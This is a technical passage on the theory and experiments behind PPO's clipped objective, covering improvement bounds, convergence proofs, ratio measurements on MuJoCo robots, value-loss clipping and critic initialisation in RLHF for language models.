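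where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the average is over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. If every ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation is therefore at most 0.1, half of what Sun and colleagues' formula allows.

The clip checks whether |r − 1| exceeds ε for the one token the model sampled. Qi and colleagues describe this as testing a single-sample estimate of total variation. In the three-token example, the true total variation is 0.25. The estimate is 0 when the model samples the first token, which happens half the time, and 0.5 when it samples either of the others. When the model samples the first token, the clip doesn't mask it, whatever its advantage, even though a quarter of the probability has moved.

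More samples in the same context would reveal the change, but a language model rarely returns to the same context. Suppose two responses to a prompt have an 80 per cent chance of choosing the same next token for as long as they are identical. The chance that they are still identical after 50 tokens is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Beyond the opening words, nearly every context in a batch therefore appears only once, and the clip applies only to the one token sampled there.

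A whole batch gives a much better estimate of the average distance than a single sampled token does. The mean of |r − 1| over many thousands of tokens is close to twice the average total variation in the contexts that the sampling policy visited. Sun and colleagues suggest dropping the clip and stopping the epochs when this mean passes a threshold. Their usual threshold of 0.25 corresponds to an average total variation of 0.125. The mean can stay below the threshold even if the policy has changed a great deal in a few contexts.

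### How the guarantee weakens with response length

The TRPO guarantee doesn't apply directly to language models. Its penalty contains 1/(1 − γ)², which becomes infinite when γ = 1, and training on language usually doesn't discount later rewards. Qi and colleagues therefore derive two bounds for responses of at most T tokens. Let ξ be the largest possible absolute reward, D the largest total variation in any context, and S the gain that the surrogate predicts, which is the average of the reward times the sum of (r − 1) over the response. Then

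true improvement ≥ S − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

and

true improvement ≥ S − 4ξ × (total variation summed over the response).

The second bound averages the sum over responses from the sampling policy. Qi and colleagues call this quantity an average token-level divergence, but it is a sum, so it also grows with response length if the change per token stays the same.

The first penalty grows with the square of the response length because the surrogate's error comes from changes that compound across pairs of positions, and a response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs. For the same D, a response ten times as long therefore has about a hundred times the penalty.

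Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1, so ξ = 1. A total variation of D at one position can add at most 2D to the surrogate, so S is at most 2TD. Comparing this with the penalty, the first bound can guarantee an improvement only if D is below 1/(T − 1), which is about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. Even if clipping kept every ratio in the vocabulary between 0.8 and 1.2, D could still reach 0.1, about 100 times that limit. At D = 0.1, the bound can't guarantee an improvement for responses longer than ten tokens. To guarantee that D stays within 0.001, clipping would have to keep the ratio between 0.998 and 1.002 for every token in every context.

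The second bound can't guarantee an improvement because its right-hand side is never positive. The surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times the summed total variation, and the penalty is 4ξ times the same sum. The bound does limit how much reward an update might lose. Sun and colleagues give a similar bound for discounted rewards, which subtracts a multiple of the average |r − 1|. That bound can't guarantee an improvement either if the discount factor γ is at least one half.

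Qi and colleagues prefer the second bound for long responses, and its penalty is much smaller when the changes are concentrated in a few positions. Suppose the policy changes by 0.1 at only one position in a 1,000-token response. The first penalty is nearly 20,000 and the second is 0.4, but the true error is zero because only one position changed. Both bounds allow for the worst possible combination of changes, so an update without a guarantee may still be good.

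### Convergence with shrinking steps

Other proofs concern where PPO ends up after many iterations, rather than whether each iteration improves the policy. In *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, Jin, Li and Wang (2024) prove that PPO with the clip converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the true expected reward is zero. Their analysis keeps the clip, the minimum and the ratio as they are in PPO, and allows several gradient steps per batch. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the number of states and actions is finite, and that each action's probability changes smoothly with the weights, which they consider realistic for neural networks.

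The main condition on the step sizes comes from classical optimisation theory. The steps must add up to infinity, so that training can travel any distance, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise eventually dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. If the steps are only required to add up to infinity and shrink towards zero, Jin and colleagues prove only that the gradient keeps returning to near zero and is small on average. Steps of 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on meet this weaker requirement, but their squares don't add up to a finite number.

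Exact convergence also requires unbiased advantage estimates. A learned critic generally introduces bias, and the proof then shows only that the gradient comes within some distance of zero, which depends on the size of the bias. A stationary point may also be a poor policy, and Jin and colleagues leave open whether PPO reaches the best one.

Jin and colleagues prove convergence without relying on the clip. They split each update into the ordinary policy gradient, an error from clipped samples and an error from reusing old samples. They show that within an iteration, a ratio can leave the clip range only for actions that started with a very low probability, below a threshold that falls as the steps shrink. The error from clipping therefore vanishes, and PPO behaves more and more like the plain policy gradient. The convergence rates of the two methods differ only by a factor equal to the number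 of steps per batch, although PPO needs fewer fresh samples for the same number of steps.

Jin and colleagues' proof requires step sizes that add up to infinity, which no real run can strictly satisfy because it ends after finitely many steps, though they consider their conditions compatible with many learning rates that people use. A constant learning rate fails even if training continues forever, because the conditions also require the steps to shrink. The proof also uses plain gradient steps, whereas standard PPO software uses Adam, which adds momentum and rescales each weight's gradient. The proof still supports the idea that the clip needn't prevent PPO from finding a stationary point when the steps become small enough.

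### Convergence with a learned critic

Jin and colleagues treat the critic's error as given. In training, the critic affects the policy's updates, and each change in the policy changes the values that the critic should predict. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse the policy and critic together in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They prove upper bounds on the average squared gradient of the true reward and on the critic's average error over a finite number of updates, with each batch reused several times.

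Their theorem allows constant step sizes, which is closer to practice, but limits them for both the policy and the critic. The policy's step size can be at most 1/(4L), where L measures how quickly the gradient of the true reward can change. The theorem also requires a coupling coefficient ρ to be below 1. This coefficient grows with the square of the policy's step size divided by the critic's, so halving the policy's step size cuts ρ to a quarter. Because the bounds contain a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), errors passing back and forth between policy and critic affect the bounds more as ρ approaches 1.

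If the advantage estimate uses the full reward that followed (λ = 1), ρ is zero because the critic's error cancels out of the average policy gradient. Otherwise, one can meet the condition by training the critic fast enough relative to the policy, without exceeding the upper limit on the critic's own learning rate. But the constants in these conditions are unknown for a large neural network, so a practitioner can't check whether the chosen learning rates satisfy them. Su and colleagues add that breaking the conditions doesn't prove that training will diverge.

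This theorem assumes that the two policies stay close, with the average KL divergence from the sampling policy below a budget κ at every step. Su and colleagues don't derive this bound from the clip, and Wang and colleagues' result on unlimited KL divergence shows why bounding the sampled ratios would not be enough to guarantee it. A trainer could stop reusing a batch when the measured KL divergence becomes too large, but Su and colleagues caution that an uncalibrated measurement on samples doesn't guarantee that the divergence is within the budget either.

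For a given KL budget, the clip adds an error proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)² to the bound on the gradient, where ε is the clip range. The factor multiplying κ is 36 at ε = 0.2 and 121 at ε = 0.1, so a narrower clip range weakens the guarantee for the same budget. A narrower range removes more gradients, which takes the update further from the true policy gradient. The actual error might not grow this way, since the formula is only an upper limit. The drift between the two policies adds a similar error proportional to κ(1 + √H)², where H is the number of steps in an episode. For a 300-token response, the factor multiplying κ is about 336.

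In a small simulated task with eight steps per episode, Su and colleagues found that the clip never took effect with 16 updates per batch but did with 64. At 64 updates, the interaction between the clip and the critic's error was about five times as large with a slow critic as with a fast one. The critic's error matters because it can change the sign of an advantage. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the theorem's rate or constants.

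Several other assumptions are hard to meet in RLHF. The critic must be able to represent the true values exactly, the trainer must not normalise the advantages, and every relevant action must keep at least a minimum probability. If that minimum applies to all of 50,000 possible tokens, it can't exceed 1/50,000. One of the error terms contains the square of its inverse, which is then at least 2.5 billion, unless a smaller limit on the ratios is known. The same term also depends on the number of possible complete responses relative to the number in the batch. Su and colleagues replace the number of possible responses in a version of their guarantee for critics that store a separate value for every state, but they note that the number of states can also grow exponentially when each state is a different text so far. They state that their guarantees do not cover neural PPO in general.

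Su and colleagues have to change several settings together to make the errors shrink as the planned run gets longer. The policy's step size scales as the number of updates to the power −3/5 and the critic's as the number of updates to the power −2/5, while the KL budget shrinks and the batches grow. Both errors then fall at least as fast as the number of updates to the power −2/5, so halving the guaranteed error takes about 5.7 times as many updates and 11 times as many fresh samples. A run with a fixed batch size, fixed learning rates and no limit on KL divergence from the sampling policy doesn't follow this schedule, whatever its clip range.

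## Measurements in simulated control tasks

The proofs don't show how far PPO moves a policy in an ordinary training run. Researchers first measured this on simulated robots, where runs are quick to repeat. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran a million timesteps in 24 minutes. The largest probability ratios were often far outside the clip range, while the average KL divergence from the sampling policy usually stayed small. Removing the clip ruined training in two studies, but other studies got good results without it by taking smaller steps or ending each iteration earlier.

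The robots move in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a whole body. The reward depends mostly on moving forward without falling. At each timestep, a small neural network takes the positions and speeds of the robot's parts and outputs a normal distribution for each joint, and the software samples the action from these distributions. The ratio therefore compares probability densities instead of probabilities, but the clipped objective is the same as for tokens.

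### The original comparison

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues compared the clip with its alternatives on seven tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million timesteps per run. They took the average reward over the last 100 episodes of each run and rescaled it so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on the task scored 1. They then averaged the 21 runs for each setting:

| Objective | Setting | Average score |
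|---|---|---|
| No clip or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clip | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

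Both penalties equal β times the KL divergence from the sampling policy, whereas the penalty in RLHF uses the divergence from a reference model. The adaptive version doubles β after an iteration if the divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target, and halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

The average score of −0.39 is negative because of one task, HalfCheetah, where the unclipped version did much worse than a random policy. The seven task scores must add up to about −2.7, so if the other six averaged 0.5, HalfCheetah scored about −5.7. The table therefore shows that training without a clip can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

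The clip's lead over the penalties is also less secure than it looks from the best scores. The best clip setting beat the best penalty by 0.08, but the clip at ε = 0.3 scored below several penalties, and Schulman and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. They tuned only ε and the penalty settings and kept the other hyperparameters fixed, so they did not tune the learning rate separately for the unclipped version.

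"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that after the first iteration on Hopper, the KL divergence from the sampling policy was about 0.02. Moving the weights further in the same direction would have lowered the clipped objective, so in this case the objective did favor a nearby policy.

### Large ratios and a small average distance

In *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) reported the first detailed measurements. They trained agents on Humanoid with TRPO, standard PPO and a version of PPO they called PPO-M, and recorded the largest ratio and the KL divergence between successive policies every 25 iterations. PPO-M keeps the clip but leaves out additions found in the standard software, such as reward scaling and a decaying learning rate.

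In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio kept exceeding 1 + ε. TRPO didn't bound the ratios either, which is less surprising because it limits only the average KL divergence. The largest KL divergence in any state was several orders of magnitude above that limit. The average can stay small despite such extremes, because in a batch of 2,048 states, a single state with a KL divergence of 10 adds only 0.005 to the mean.

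Two papers from the same group reported different results for the mean KL divergence. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that standard PPO controlled it but PPO-M did not, and they concluded that one of the additions, rather than the clip, was keeping the policies close. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurements and found that both versions controlled it, judged against the limit of 0.07 they had set for TRPO. They thanked a colleague for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO but didn't say whether it explained the difference. The later result is safer to rely on, but it applies to agents trained with the best hyperparameters the group found, so it doesn't show that the clip would control the mean at a badly chosen learning rate.

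The additions still affected how the mean KL divergence changed during training. It rose with PPO-M, while with standard PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. A decaying learning rate could produce that fall, but the measurements don't isolate the cause.

Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the surrogate objective and the true reward along the direction of an actual update, to check whether raising the surrogate still raised the reward. Early in training the two rose together, but later a step that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. For PPO this still happened when they estimated the update from several orders of magnitude more samples, so noise alone can't explain it. A small average KL divergence may therefore not be enough to make the surrogate reliable. These plots predate the bug report, so they should be read with some caution.

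### Training without the clip

PPO had outperformed TRPO on most of the 2017 control tasks, and many researchers credited the clip. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by separating the clip from the additions. They listed nine of these, including reward scaling, normalised observations, a special initialisation of the weights, a cap on the length of the gradient and a clipped version of the critic's loss. They also trained a version of PPO without the ratio clip, for which they searched over combinations of the additions. Each average comes from at least 80 agents, and the table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

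| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-M: clip, no additions | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| PPO without the clip, with additions | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |

The intervals for standard PPO and the unclipped version overlap on Hopper and Humanoid but not on Walker2d, where standard PPO scored about 15 per cent higher. The unclipped version had a higher average than PPO-M on all three tasks, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that good performance doesn't require the clip and that the additions often matter more. Their TRPO results support the second point. With similar additions, TRPO's score rose from 586 to 1,030 on Humanoid, above standard PPO's, and from 2,043 to 2,466 on Hopper.

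The comparison doesn't isolate the clip's contribution. It includes no version that lacks both the clip and the additions, so the unclipped version may have beaten PPO-M only because of the additions. The unclipped version also got a wider hyperparameter search than standard PPO, which used a fixed set of additions. The Humanoid scores seem to come from early in learning, since PPO averaged about 6,600 near the end of Wang and colleagues' 20-million-timestep Humanoid experiments.

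### Small steps in place of the clip

The result seems to contradict the −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues had reported for training without a clip. The learning rates that Engstrom and colleagues' search selected for the policy suggest an explanation:

| Task | Standard PPO | PPO-M | Without the clip | Standard ÷ unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0000725 | 5.5 |
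| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00017 | 0.00006 | 5.0 |
| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00009 | 0.00002 | 7.5 |

Without the clip, the best learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. All the versions made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 timesteps. With the Adam optimiser, each weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a rate 7.5 times lower reduces how far the weights can move in a given number of steps by about the same factor. If the policy hardly moves within an iteration, few probability ratios reach the limits of the clip range.

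The unclipped runs differed from standard PPO in more than the learning rate. They capped the length of the gradient, while the setting listed for standard PPO appears to mean no cap. They used a lower λ for the advantages (0.85 or 0.925 instead of 0.95), which reduces noise by relying more on the critic. They also gave the entropy term a non-zero weight, and on Walker2d and Hopper they scaled and clipped the rewards differently. Any of these differences could have helped to stabilise training. The lower learning rate is the most natural substitute for the clip because it limits the policy's movement most directly, but the experiment doesn't prove that it was responsible.

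Wang and colleagues disputed the idea that PPO could do without the clip. They tested one variant with a wider range, ε = 0.6, and another with no clip. Both failed on every control task, and their rewards fluctuated dramatically. The largest ratios and KL divergences were far greater than with ε = 0.2, and at ε = 0.6 the KL divergence in a single state reached 40. They concluded that the clip is indispensable, even though it doesn't strictly limit the ratios.

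The only learning rate Wang and colleagues list for the control tasks is 0.0003, which is 4 to 15 times the rates that worked best without the clip for Engstrom and colleagues. If Wang and colleagues' unclipped runs also used 0.0003, the two results are compatible, because removing the clip lets the policy move too far at a learning rate that suits clipped training but has less effect at a much lower rate. Neither group reported a direct test, which would remove only the clip and compare several learning rates.

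### Tighter limits on the policy

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on six control tasks with ten seeds each. With the standard ε = 0.2, which sets the upper clip bound at 1.2, the largest ratio exceeded 4 on almost all tasks. The largest KL divergence grew during training. One likely reason for the large ratios is that updates for other samples push a clipped ratio further outside the clip range, an effect covered by their first theorem.

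The rollback, a stricter limit that pushes clipped ratios back towards the range, reduced the largest ratios. It also reduced the share of ratios outside the range, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the rollback version used ε = 0.3 on most tasks.

The final method, Truly PPO, drops the ratio test. It keeps r·A for every sample and subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the sampling policy only when that divergence has passed a threshold and the change in policy has increased r·A. On most tasks the threshold was 0.03 and the multiple was 5. Late in training, Truly PPO had a higher average reward than PPO on five of the six tasks, including 4,085 against 3,276 on Walker2d, but a lower one on Swimmer, at 94 against 100. This suggests that the uncontrolled movement reduced PPO's reward somewhat, although each of the new methods also had its own tuned settings.

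However, a strict limit doesn't ensure good performance by itself. TRPO explicitly controls the average KL divergence. In the same experiments, it did slightly better than PPO on Walker2d but averaged 4,254 on Humanoid, against PPO's 6,621. Wang and colleagues suggest that TRPO's approximations become inaccurate when the robot has many joints.

### Stopping each iteration early

Sun and colleagues studied how the learning rate and the number of epochs affect the ratios. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the clip failed to bound the ratios at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, whatever the value of ε. On harder tasks, the reward also stopped improving early in training. Decreasing the learning rate linearly to zero improved training, but some ratios still went far outside the clip range. With the same decay and ε = 0.1, more epochs per batch spread the ratios wider, and they describe this growth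 as unbounded.

Their alternative to the clip allows up to 20 epochs per batch but ends the iteration once the average |r − 1| passes 0.25. Over five seeds, it clearly outperformed both PPO and TRPO on Ant, Walker2d, Humanoid and a humanoid stand-up task. It started from a learning rate of 0.0003, so training without a clip doesn't always need the very low rates that Engstrom and colleagues found. Stopping early and using a low learning rate both limit how far the policy moves on one batch.

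They also ran a comparison with fewer changes, adding to clipped PPO a rule that ends the iteration when the estimated KL divergence passes 0.01. This kept the ratios well bounded on the four tasks where they plotted them, and it raised the reward substantially on Ant, HalfCheetah and both humanoid tasks. Since both versions had the clip, the improvement must have come from stopping early.

Stopping at a KL divergence of 0.05 produced about the same smallest and largest ratios as stopping at an average |r − 1| of 0.25, but a much smaller average |r − 1|. The most extreme ratio in a batch, which many of these studies report, is therefore a poor measure of how far the policy has moved overall.

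Some of the advantage may depend on small batches. PPO improved greatly on Ant and both humanoid tasks when Sun and colleagues trained it with ten parallel workers and averaged the workers' gradients. On Ant, PPO with ten workers did better than their own method with one worker and about as well as it did with ten. They suggest that averaging makes the gradient less noisy.

### Simple tasks where clipping fails

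Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) argued in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that some of the clip's weaknesses do not appear on the standard benchmarks, and they built small artificial tasks to expose them.

In one task, the action is a single number. The reward peaks near −0.9 and is only noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. PPO quickly finds the peak and narrows its distribution around it, but after about ten iterations the policy drifts away and the reward collapses. This happens because narrowing the distribution makes the gradient larger. For an action two standard deviations from the mean, the gradient of the log density with respect to the mean is 2 divided by the standard deviation, so it becomes ten times as large when the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01. One sample can then move the policy out of the interval in a single step, because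 the clip doesn't limit the step's size. From there, the policy is unlikely to find the peak again because its distribution is so narrow.

This failure is rare in MuJoCo tasks because their rewards change smoothly, the simulator limits the range of actions, and many implementations use a standard deviation that doesn't depend on the state, which keeps it from shrinking quickly.

Another task, in which the policy picks one of 100 actions, is closer to choosing a token. About half of the actions give no reward, about half give 0.5, and a single action gives 1. PPO with the clip got stuck on the actions worth 0.5 in about half of the runs. If a batch contains no sample of the best action, the actions worth 0.5 look better than average, and training tends to raise their probabilities by the full amount the clip allows. Suppose all 100 actions start at 1 per cent, and the probability of each of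 the 49 actions worth 0.5 grows by a fifth in each of three iterations. Their total probability rises from 49 to about 85 per cent. If the others shrink in proportion, the best action falls to 0.3 per cent, so the policy becomes even less likely to sample it.

The failure became more common as Hsu and colleagues increased the number of actions from 10 to 100. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 100 helped, but 15 per cent of the runs still failed. When they replaced the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the current policy to the sampling policy, all 20 runs succeeded. Small steps can therefore limit the size of each update without correcting the clip's bias toward certain actions.

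### From robots to language models

The ratios on robots are extreme partly because the actions are continuous and have many dimensions. An action for Humanoid sets 17 joints at once, and PPO calculates one ratio for all 17 together. If the standard deviation shrinks by 4 per cent at every joint, the density at the mean doubles, because (1/0.96)¹⁷ is about 2.0. A language model has a separate ratio for each token, and because a probability can't exceed 1, only a token that started below 25 per cent can reach a ratio above 4. The failure on the narrow reward peak also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because the gradient of a token's log probability with respect to any logit always lies between −1 and 1.

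The robots' training also reuses each batch much more. With 2,048 timesteps, minibatches of 32 and up to 20 epochs, Sun and colleagues' method can take up to 1,280 gradient steps per iteration, compared with eight for InstructGPT. Extra epochs may therefore affect the ratios much less in a typical RLHF run. Learning rates don't carry over either, since the robots' networks have only two layers of 64 units.

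Hsu and colleagues' task with 100 actions resembles choosing a token from a vocabulary, because the choices are discrete and a good one can be rare. But their policy has to discover the best action by trying it, whereas a fine-tuned language model already gives most of the probability to a few plausible tokens. The problem would matter mainly when the model almost never writes the best continuation.

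These experiments also don't measure distance from a reference model, because they don't use one. A simulated robot starts with a nearly random policy and has to change it a lot to learn anything. The simulator computes the reward, which, unlike a reward model's score, stays accurate however much the policy changes.

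## Experiments on the value loss

PPO raises or lowers a token's probability depending on the sign of the token's advantage, which comes from the critic. The clip limits how far an update can usefully move that probability, but it doesn't correct a wrong sign. On simulated robots, a plain policy gradient method with no clip matched PPO once its critic was trained more. In language models that write long chains of reasoning, a badly initialised critic made PPO collapse despite the standard clip range.

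### From predictions to advantages

The critic learns by minimising the squared error (V − V_target)². In the simplest version, V_target is the reward that followed. If responses with the same opening score 1 half the time and 0 the other half, a prediction of 0.5 gives the smallest average squared error, so the critic learns the average outcome.

Generalized advantage estimation starts from the change in the prediction at each token:

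δₜ = reward at token t + γ × V(after the token) − V(before the token).

The advantage then adds up the changes from that token onwards, giving later ones less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ × δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δₜ₊₂ + …

Zheng and colleagues derive this sum as a weighted average of simpler estimates. Each estimate uses the actual rewards for a fixed number of tokens (one, two, three or more) and the critic's prediction for the rest. Each has λ times the weight of the one before. RLHF software usually sets γ to 1 and λ to 0.95.

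The table compares two critics on a three-token response with a reward of 1.0 at the end and no penalty for departing from the reference model. One critic is accurate, and the other predicts 1.1 instead of 0.7 before the second token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| δ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
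| Faulty prediction before the token | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| δ | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.20 |

The second token improved the response, but the faulty critic gives it a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Changing λ wouldn't help, because an overestimate of 0.4 before a token always lowers that token's advantage by 0.4. The overestimate also raises the previous token's advantage by (1 − λ) × 0.4, which is 0.02 here. At λ = 0 the first token's advantage would have risen from 0.2 to 0.6, and at λ = 1 it would not have changed.

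An error in the value prediction before a token affects every token the model might write there equally. Su and colleagues use the fact that such errors cancel out of the average policy gradient. They cancel only over many samples from the same context, but contexts rarely recur in language modeling, so the errors remain as noise within a batch. Errors in the predictions after a token depend on which token the model wrote, so they don't cancel even on average when λ is below 1.

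### Two routes to policy movement

If the faulty critic repeated its mistake, the second token would get a negative advantage in every iteration. The clip would remove the token's gradient whenever the ratio fell below 0.8, but the range resets each time the model samples again. If each iteration lowered the token's probability by a fifth, about 11 per cent of the original probability would remain after ten iterations. The clip slows this decline but doesn't reverse it, and only a better critic or the penalty for departing from the reference model would push the probability back up.

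The value loss can also move the policy directly if the critic and the policy share a network. Suppose both use an internal feature h, the critic predicts V = h, and the log odds of some token are 2h − 2. At h = 0.5, the critic predicts 0.5 and the token has a probability of 27 per cent. If the observed reward is 1, the value loss pushes h up to 1, which corrects the prediction but also raises the token's probability to 50 per cent. The token's ratio is now 1.86, and the clip can't prevent this because the change came from the value loss, not the token's advantage.

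The coefficient c₁ weights the value loss relative to the clipped term. Schulman and colleagues set it to 1 for Atari games. For robot tasks, where the policy and critic were separate networks, they called it irrelevant, since it then scales only the critic's gradient. The Adam optimiser largely cancels such a constant factor.

Most RLHF set-ups that use a critic give it a network separate from the policy's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) compared this design with a shared network and found that separate networks earned clearly more reward. Separate networks need more memory, but they also let the critic start from the reward model's weights. The comparison measured reward rather than policy movement, so it doesn't establish that interference from the value loss caused the shared network's lower reward.

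### Clipping the value loss

Many PPO implementations clip the critic's loss as well. With V_old as the critic's prediction when the model generated the batch, the usual formula is

value loss = max( (V − V_target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε_v, V_old + ε_v) − V_target)² ).

Suppose V_old is 0.5, the target is 1.0 and ε_v is 0.2. If training has raised the prediction to 0.8, the unclipped term is 0.04 and the clipped term is 0.09. The loss is the larger term, 0.09, which is constant, so the gradient is zero. If training on other samples has lowered the prediction to 0.2, the unclipped term is 0.64 and the clipped term is 0.49. The unclipped term is now larger, and its gradient pushes the prediction back up. As with the policy clip, moving a prediction more than ε_v towards its target in one iteration doesn't reduce the loss further, but training on other samples can still move it past that limit.

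Unlike the policy's clip range, ε_v depends on the scale of the rewards. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation training on Reddit posts with ε_v = 0.2 and a critic that started from the reward model. For one response they print, the reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. If 0.65 were the typical final score, the critic's prediction at the first token would have to rise by about 5.5, which would take 28 iterations at 0.2 each. The run had about 1,950 iterations, so the delay would mostly affect the beginning.

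These summarisation runs worked well with value clipping, but they don't show that it helped. Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with and without its nine additions on control tasks, but they changed value clipping along with the other additions, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. There is also reason to expect harm, because value clipping slows the critic, and the experiments that follow suggest that critics often learn too slowly already.

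### More critic training on simulated robots

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that PPO outperforms the plain policy gradient mainly because its critic gets more training. Their PPO made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps each for the policy and the critic. The plain method normally takes one step for each per batch.

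Wang, Zhang and Gao first tested whether staying inside the clip range improves results. On Hopper, PPO with ten epochs consistently broke the ratio bound at ε = 0.2. PPO with one epoch and the plain policy gradient both kept their ratios within the bound but earned less reward. Wang, Zhang and Gao attribute the lower reward to the critic, which gets only a tenth of the training when the epochs are cut from ten to one. Another version kept ten epochs but used the whole batch for every step, leaving only ten steps per iteration. It failed completely, and its critic's predictions were far from the actual returns.

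In the main experiment, the plain method still took a single policy step per batch, and only the number of critic steps was increased. The reward rose with the number of critic steps and levelled off at about 50 steps. From there on, the reward was comparable to PPO's on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and higher on Ant and Humanoid, with five random seeds per task. As the reward rose, the critic's error shrank and eventually fluctuated around zero.

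They also compared λ = 0.95 with λ = 1. The plain method took 100 critic steps per batch. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation:

| Method | λ | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.95 | 2,602 ± 232 | 3,458 ± 647 | 4,929 ± 807 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 2,323 ± 436 | 3,124 ± 988 | 4,381 ± 222 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 1,965 ± 478 | 2,528 ± 507 | 4,489 ± 2,700 |
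| PPO | 1 | 1,611 ± 541 | 1,432 ± 612 | 2,604 ± 1,238 |

Setting λ to 1 reduced the plain method's performance by about 10 per cent on each task, and PPO's by more than 40 per cent on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Results vary widely between seeds, particularly for PPO on HalfCheetah, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Wang, Zhang and Gao conclude that accurate value estimation matters more than the choice of policy objective or the enforcement of a trust region. They still consider the clip useful because PPO trains the policy and the critic in the same loop, and the clip slows changes to the policy while the critic adjusts. It also allows several policy updates per batch, which makes better use of the samples.

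The comparison with PPO has weaknesses. The plain method used a learning rate of 0.0007 on four of the five tasks, while PPO used 0.0003. PPO also ran without reward scaling or a decaying learning rate, two of the additions that Engstrom and colleagues studied. On Ant and Humanoid, PPO improved greatly with two epochs and minibatches of 512, or only eight policy steps per batch. If the critic's steps also fell to eight, as they would in a shared loop, too little critic training can't have been the main problem on those two tasks. Wang, Zhang and Gao say that the default settings updated the policy too aggressively there.

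They also give a theoretical reason for training the critic faster than the policy. In chaotic physical systems, small differences grow quickly, so a tiny change in the policy can greatly change the reward. In their analysis, a policy step of size s can change the true value by an amount proportional to s^α, with α below 1, while the critic's prediction changes only in proportion to its own step size. With α = 0.5, a policy step 100 times smaller would reduce the change in value only tenfold. The critic therefore needs several steps, or a higher learning rate, to keep up.

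This argument depends on continuous physical dynamics, which text generation doesn't have. Wang, Zhang and Gao say their findings might extend to language models in principle, but don't claim that they do. In robotics, the critic also starts from random weights and rewards arrive throughout an episode, whereas in RLHF the critic usually starts from a trained network and the main reward comes only at the end. The plain method takes one policy step per batch, so its success doesn't show that PPO could take hundreds of steps without a clip.

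### Starting the critic from the reward model

The critic can be initialised from a reward model because both networks read text and output a number. However, the reward model is trained to score only the last token of a complete response. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs at earlier tokens are almost always negative, so the new critic starts with negative predictions there. They still got good results on summaries of at most 53 tokens. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the summaries of their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

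The same practice failed on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1. With standard PPO, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers did not reward short responses more highly, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found that they were systematically higher for earlier tokens.

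Yuan and colleagues traced this pattern to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to give lower scores to less complete text, so the copy predicts more and more reward as the response goes on. Each rise looks like an improvement made by the latest token. If the prediction rises by 0.01 at every token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end gains 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 in advantage, while the fifth token from the end gains only about 0.045. They conclude that this bias leads the model towards shorter responses. If the trainer also subtracts the batch average from the advantages, those of the later tokens can become negative.

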